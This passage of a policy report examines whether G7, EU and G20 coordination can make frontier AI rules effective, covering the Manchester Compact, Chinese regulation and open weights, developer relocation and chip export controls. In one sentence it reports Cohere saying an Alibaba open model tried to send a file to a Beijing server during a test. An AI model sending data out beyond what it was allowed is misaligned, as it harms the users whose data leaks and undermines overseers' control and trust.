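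Progress since then has been slow. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still discussing with his G7 counterparts whether to set up an international AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In mid-October Japan's finance minister said the G7 planned to rehearse its response to AI risks in the financial system, but officials gave no date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*).

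The digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, which mentions a high-level expert group as one option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Macron had described a platform for common standards four months earlier, and the ministers were still considering who might work on it.

### Could the G7 enforce a standard?

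Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force as a model for making the labs' proposed standards binding. The G7 created it in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force reviews how well countries apply them and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky, so ignoring the standards can seriously damage a country's economy.

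The standards Brookings proposes mainly cover competition, such as fair access to computing power for smaller companies, and audits of how large companies behave. The G7 could use the same method for safety tests. Its members would agree on a test for, say, hacking ability, and each would pass a law making the test a condition of selling a model in its territory.

By Microsoft's usage rates, the EU has about 10 per cent of the world's AI users. Adding the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan brings the total to about 15 per cent, so a lab that refused the test would lose access to half as many users again as under an EU rule alone:

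15% / 10% = 1.5

This would raise the cost to a lab of leaving rather than complying, especially as users in these countries are more likely than most to pay. Washington would also find it harder to retaliate against the trade of ten or twenty countries than that of one, provided their governments stayed together. They might not, since each could hope to get better access to American models by dropping out.

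If the United States joined, the group's share of users would rise only to 22 per cent, but the standard would be much stronger because the American government could enforce it on the labs directly, including for models they never sell. The comparison with money laundering is weakest here, because the United States has strongly supported anti-money-laundering standards for decades, whereas its current policy on frontier AI is almost entirely voluntary.

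Britain, Canada and Japan could start smaller, by each requiring labs to submit the safety report they already prepare for the AI Office. This would take a lab little extra work, so it would have little reason to withdraw its products, and the three governments would no longer have to rely on labs' goodwill for basic information about the models their citizens use.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

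The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Korea as well as the G7 countries and the EU, so it matches developers' locations much better than the G7 does. By Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, G20 members host the developers of all 89 credited models (counting Hong Kong as part of China), compared with 53 for the G7 and EU countries.

Agreeing on anything specific will also be harder. The G20 can't make binding law and works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each insist on weaker wording. Even the G7, which has far fewer members, has only a voluntary code. A compact on independent checks would be useful if it specified who does the checking, which models they can see and what happens when a model fails, but the plan as announced doesn't settle those points.

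*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), from the magazine Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. There is a case for this order, since a British law that differed from everyone else's could give labs a reason to launch elsewhere first. But without waiting for the G20, Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test frontier models sold in Britain. Britain would then be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it already required at home.

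## Can developers in China and elsewhere undo the effect of G7 and EU rules?

Even if the G7 and EU countries agreed on strict rules for frontier models, the rules could lose force in three ways:

- Labs elsewhere could build models with the same abilities and fewer safeguards.
- A developer could publish a capable model's weights, and copies would spread to places where no regulator could recall them.
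- Developers could move to a country with lighter rules, or shift their training or releases there.

### Rival labs

How much a rival lab matters depends on the harm. Suppose G7 and EU rules cover 90 per cent of the world's AI use and require a safeguard that halves some harm. If the harm comes from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, the total falls by:

0.9 × 50% = 45%

But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose a model from the other 10 per cent, so the reduction in that harm could be close to zero. Rules on American labs protect against deliberate misuse only while every unregulated model is too weak to be much help.

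Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, and they come from many more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. One of them is Meituan, a food-delivery company that began competing only in June 2026. Voluntary commitments from a handful of companies, like those the White House obtained, would easily leave out such a newcomer.

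Five of the leading Chinese developers release their models in different ways:

| Developer | Background | Release practice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | Publishes the weights of its main models |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Publishes many Qwen models, but kept its newest flagship closed |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Publishes weights, but large commercial users of Kimi K3 need a licence |
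| Z.ai | Spun out of Tsinghua University | Publishes weights, including those of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Keeps its main models closed and publishes some others |

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can share them or train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The AI Act still applies to a German company that builds a product on the model, but it does little to stop a criminal from misusing a copy.

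Withdrawing an open model doesn't remove the models that others have built from it. In September 2025, researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. K2 Think would still work if Alibaba deleted every Qwen model from its website.

The cost of hardware is only a weak barrier. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But an attacker doesn't need full capacity, which is for serving many users at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs:

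500 / 80 ≈ 6.3, or at least 7 chips

If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, seven chips cost $21 an hour. Governments could make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but an order for seven chips would look like thousands of legitimate orders.

Chinese labs have had commercial reasons to publish their models. They lack the chips to serve every customer while training their next models, and customers who download a model can run it on their own computers. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) adds that developers hope to win market share and then sell cloud and support services. According to Webster, start-ups have also seen how much attention DeepSeek got, and such attention helps them attract investors and staff.

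Some labs now want more revenue from their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 was an early sign of this, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of what large companies earn from Alibaba's next open-weight model. In November, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, although it had published those of earlier flagship models (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

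Licence fees don't improve safety, because criminals won't apply for a licence. Closed weights do, because Alibaba can monitor Qwen4-Max for misuse and cut off the users responsible. But the trend towards closed weights is far from complete. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only a month earlier, and Mistral, which is based in the EU, publishes the weights of its largest model.

### China as a regulator

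China had binding rules on generative AI a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in 2023. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. A Lawfare article describes registration as a condition of survival for Chinese AI companies. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

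A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company has to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

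These pass marks are more definite than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, but they mostly concern what a chatbot says. The list of risks begins with political content and also includes discrimination and violations of privacy. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a lab could publish a model's weights for foreigners, or use a model internally, without registering it under these rules.

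China's measures on frontier risks have mostly been voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments similar to those of Western labs. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers the risks of people losing control of AI and of AI helping people make weapons. Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control in a speech in July 2026, but China doesn't seem to have a binding rule, like the AI Act's, that requires labs to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

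Chinese export controls may fill part of this gap. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. Cheung and Wang think the government is moving towards a system like this (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

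On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

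Days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained state approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). Foreigners were already using both companies' models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the approval is for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The proposed controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection.

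The American order against Anthropic did the opposite, cutting off foreigners' online use of a model whose weights had never left the company. China's approach is more useful for controlling open weights, because a government can stop online access at any time but can only prevent the spread of weights before they are published. China's controls might still do little for foreigners' safety, because their stated purpose is to protect China's national security and core technology. A reviewer might therefore approve a model that mainly endangers people elsewhere.

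Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet so closely, but he thinks a hacking threat to Chinese interests might.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes private AI firms in China as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives. If so, China's government may have more power in practice over its labs than the American government has over OpenAI or Google. G7 and EU rules don't determine how China's government uses that power.

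### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute as well as policies to promote the industry (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). The statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

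By the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean developer had reached the act's compute threshold by July 2026, so for now the act's safety duties for the largest models could apply only to foreign labs. The South Korean government is paying for computing power to help local companies build better models. The country looks more like a possible partner for the G7 than a place where developers could avoid G7 rules.

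The United Arab Emirates is closer to a refuge. It has no law like the AI Act, it has plenty of money and energy, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the weights of its Falcon models. OpenAI and the local company G42 are among the partners in a very large data centre there. But the data centre runs on American chips, which need American export licences. A lab could train in Abu Dhabi to avoid a European or Californian rule on training sites, but it would have trouble doing so if the US government objected.

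### When do companies move?

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models regulation as a game between governments and companies. It first considers one country, which treats the rest of the world as fixed. The government decides whether to regulate activity on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling in that country. Finally, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its rule to activity abroad.

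Suppose a French rule on training would cost a lab €50 million a year, and training in another country would cost €20 million a year more than training in France. Moving saves the lab €30 million. But if France applies the rule to every model sold there, a lab that moves and keeps its French customers pays:

€50 million + €20 million = €70 million

The company then has no reason to move. In this game, rules end up weak when companies can move easily and the government can't or won't regulate them after they leave. Rules stay strong when a company has assets that are hard to move, or expects the government to extend its rules abroad. The United States extended its rules in this way with the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe.

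The AI Act already applies to foreign labs, which removes most of the benefit of moving abroad. Lancieri and colleagues point to copyright as a possible gap. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where courts ruled this fair use, and Europeans could still use the service. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it isn't settled whether that law covers training outside the EU, so a lab may have a reason to train its models elsewhere.

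Governments also respond to each other. A company can reward a country for light rules with jobs and exports, as technology companies did in Ireland, while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Governments may also weaken their rules because they fear losing a technological race. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold see the Trump administration's January 2025 order on AI as an example, because it signalled light regulation to attract investment.

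But competition between countries can also spread strict rules. One route is the Brussels Effect, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Companies may also ask governments to agree on one set of rules. This works only if governments don't disagree too strongly. When each insists on its own rules regardless of the consequences, the market splits, and companies make separate products or leave.

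Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to split in this way, with some cooperation inside blocs such as the United States and Europe. Since they wrote, both the American and Chinese governments have used or proposed export controls on AI models, which fits the forecast. However, they also expected access to data to replace chips as the main bottleneck, which looks premature, since Moonshot had to stop accepting new users in July 2026 because it lacked computing power.

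### Threats and actual moves

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters out of the G7 and EU countries to escape AI rules, though there have been threats to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and it committed to stay in its settlement with California's attorney general.

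Companies have delayed products in Europe, but delaying a release is different from relocating. A lab that keeps a model out of the EU gives up its customers there, and European users are protected from the model because they don't have it, even if they would rather have it.

The best-documented departure is that of Manus, which moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase. According to The Straits Times, the authorities also investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, tightened the rules on overseas deals, and expanded travel restrictions on leading AI staff at private companies. A Chinese lab would now find it very difficult to move to a country with lighter rules.

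AI developers can move training abroad more easily than they can move the whole company. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy for use in China. They were avoiding American chip controls rather than safety rules, but a lab could also train abroad to avoid a safety rule that covered only training within a country's borders. Rules based on where a company is located or sells its products are harder to avoid.

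### The value of a head start

One reply to the problem of rival labs is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the leading labs' models, so rules on those labs cover the newest abilities first. If the next lab is six months behind, the world has that long to prepare before a second lab's models have the same abilities.

Suppose a new American model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If the law makes the developer keep the model from criminals and warn software companies, a hospital in Lyon has about six months to update its systems before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. Updating within three months would keep it safe from those flaws, but if it took a year, the rule would only have delayed the danger, and the hospital would be exposed for about six months.

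The head start also depends on regulators targeting abilities that weaker models lack, which the June order against Anthropic may not have done. There is better evidence of a gap in hacking in general. Webster cites a joint American and British government analysis that rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking.

Whether regulation would eliminate the American lead, as critics worry, depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If a test delayed the release of every American model by a month, a six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there, because labs could continue their research while officials tested the models. A rule that slowed the research itself would shrink the lead further each year.

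A head start also gives defenders time to prepare before open weights appear, but it doesn't help if a leading lab relocates, because the lab would take its lead with it.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of some of the machines that make them. If these controls slow Chinese labs, they lengthen the head start of developers in G7 and EU countries.

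The evidence that they work is mixed. Leading Chinese AI founders put the country's shortage of computing power at roughly two years, according to Cheung and Wang. If American capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, China would have less computing power than the United States by a factor of:

3.3² ≈ 11

Yet China's best models are only months behind. Chinese labs have evidently made up for much of the shortage with more efficient methods, and perhaps by training on American models' answers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage as a managed condition rather than a crisis, but one that still takes up engineers' time because they have to adapt models to Chinese chips.

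Those chips are improving. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Gul. The controls have probably helped China's chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue (ETO, *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. But according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a commentary critical of the controls, China has itself blocked American chips while Huawei mass-produces replacements.

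Chip controls probably slow Chinese labs, but by much less than the chip shortage suggests. They are more useful against relocation, because a lab that moves to the Gulf or South-East Asia will still want American chips. But labs can get around the controls by renting chips, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done.

Controls on chip exports may do harm by encouraging Chinese labs to release open-weight models. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open models as a deliberate response to the shortage of computing power. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the rise of Chinese open-weight models to the period just after the first controls and the launch of ChatGPT. With better access to chips, Chinese labs might serve more foreign customers from their own computers and have less reason to publish their weights. But they might also use the chips to catch up, and the United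 States can't easily get the first result without risking the second.

### Foreign labs want customers

Chinese labs want to sell to companies in rich countries, which gives those countries' governments some influence over the labs. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) reports that more foreign companies are turning to Chinese models.

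Legal pressure has already changed one release. ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after major film studios threatened to sue, as Gul recounts. Customers' worries may matter too. In October Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but a bank choosing a supplier would still want an explanation. The following month, Alibaba emphasized safety when it launched Qwen4-Max. It said it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills and had trained it not to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

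DeepSeek's experience in Italy shows how far this influence goes. In January 2025 the company told the Italian data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. A year later DeepSeek settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority by agreeing to warn users more clearly that its answers could be wrong. But anyone in Italy could download DeepSeek's model weights throughout.

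Developers' desire to sell in G7 and EU countries therefore largely keeps them from escaping the rules by relocating, since a lab that moves to Dubai still has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe. It only partly addresses the problem of rival labs, because the rules cover the models they sell in G7 and EU countries but not those they sell only elsewhere. It does little about open weights, because a developer can give a model away without having any business in Europe to lose.

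### Does this call for an agreement with China?

Developers in China and elsewhere cannot undo the effect of most G7 and EU rules. The EU can protect children from manipulative chatbots, and California can protect whistleblowers, whatever China does. An international agreement matters for dangers that a single model without safeguards can cause anywhere, such as attacks on power grids or help with biological weapons. Once a capable model's weights are public, the three replies deal with those dangers for a limited time at most, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

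Even a narrow agreement between the American and Chinese governments could be useful. Each could require developers to test models for a few dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and to withhold the weights of any model that fails. China's proposed security reviews could include such tests. The other G7 and EU countries would have to apply the same rule to their own developers, including Mistral, or those developers could publish dangerous weights instead.

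Such a rule would also be easier to check than most promises about AI. Once a lab has published a model, any government can download it and run the tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This would make a breach hard to hide, though still impossible to reverse. An agreement on closed or unreleased models would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need access to the labs.

Both governments have a reason to want this. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials are deeply worried that the United States could use Claude Mythos against Chinese software. An open model with similar abilities would threaten both countries' hospitals and banks, whoever published it.

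Lancieri and colleagues are sceptical of broad international agreement, which they think would require a shared belief that AI threatens humanity. A rule on publishing model weights would require less, since each government only has to fear attacks on its own territory. Agreeing on what each side gets in return would be harder. Asia Society's report identifies American export controls as a main Chinese grievance, so China may ask for more chips. If the United States agreed, it would gain some control over open weights but lose part of the head start that makes its own rules effective.
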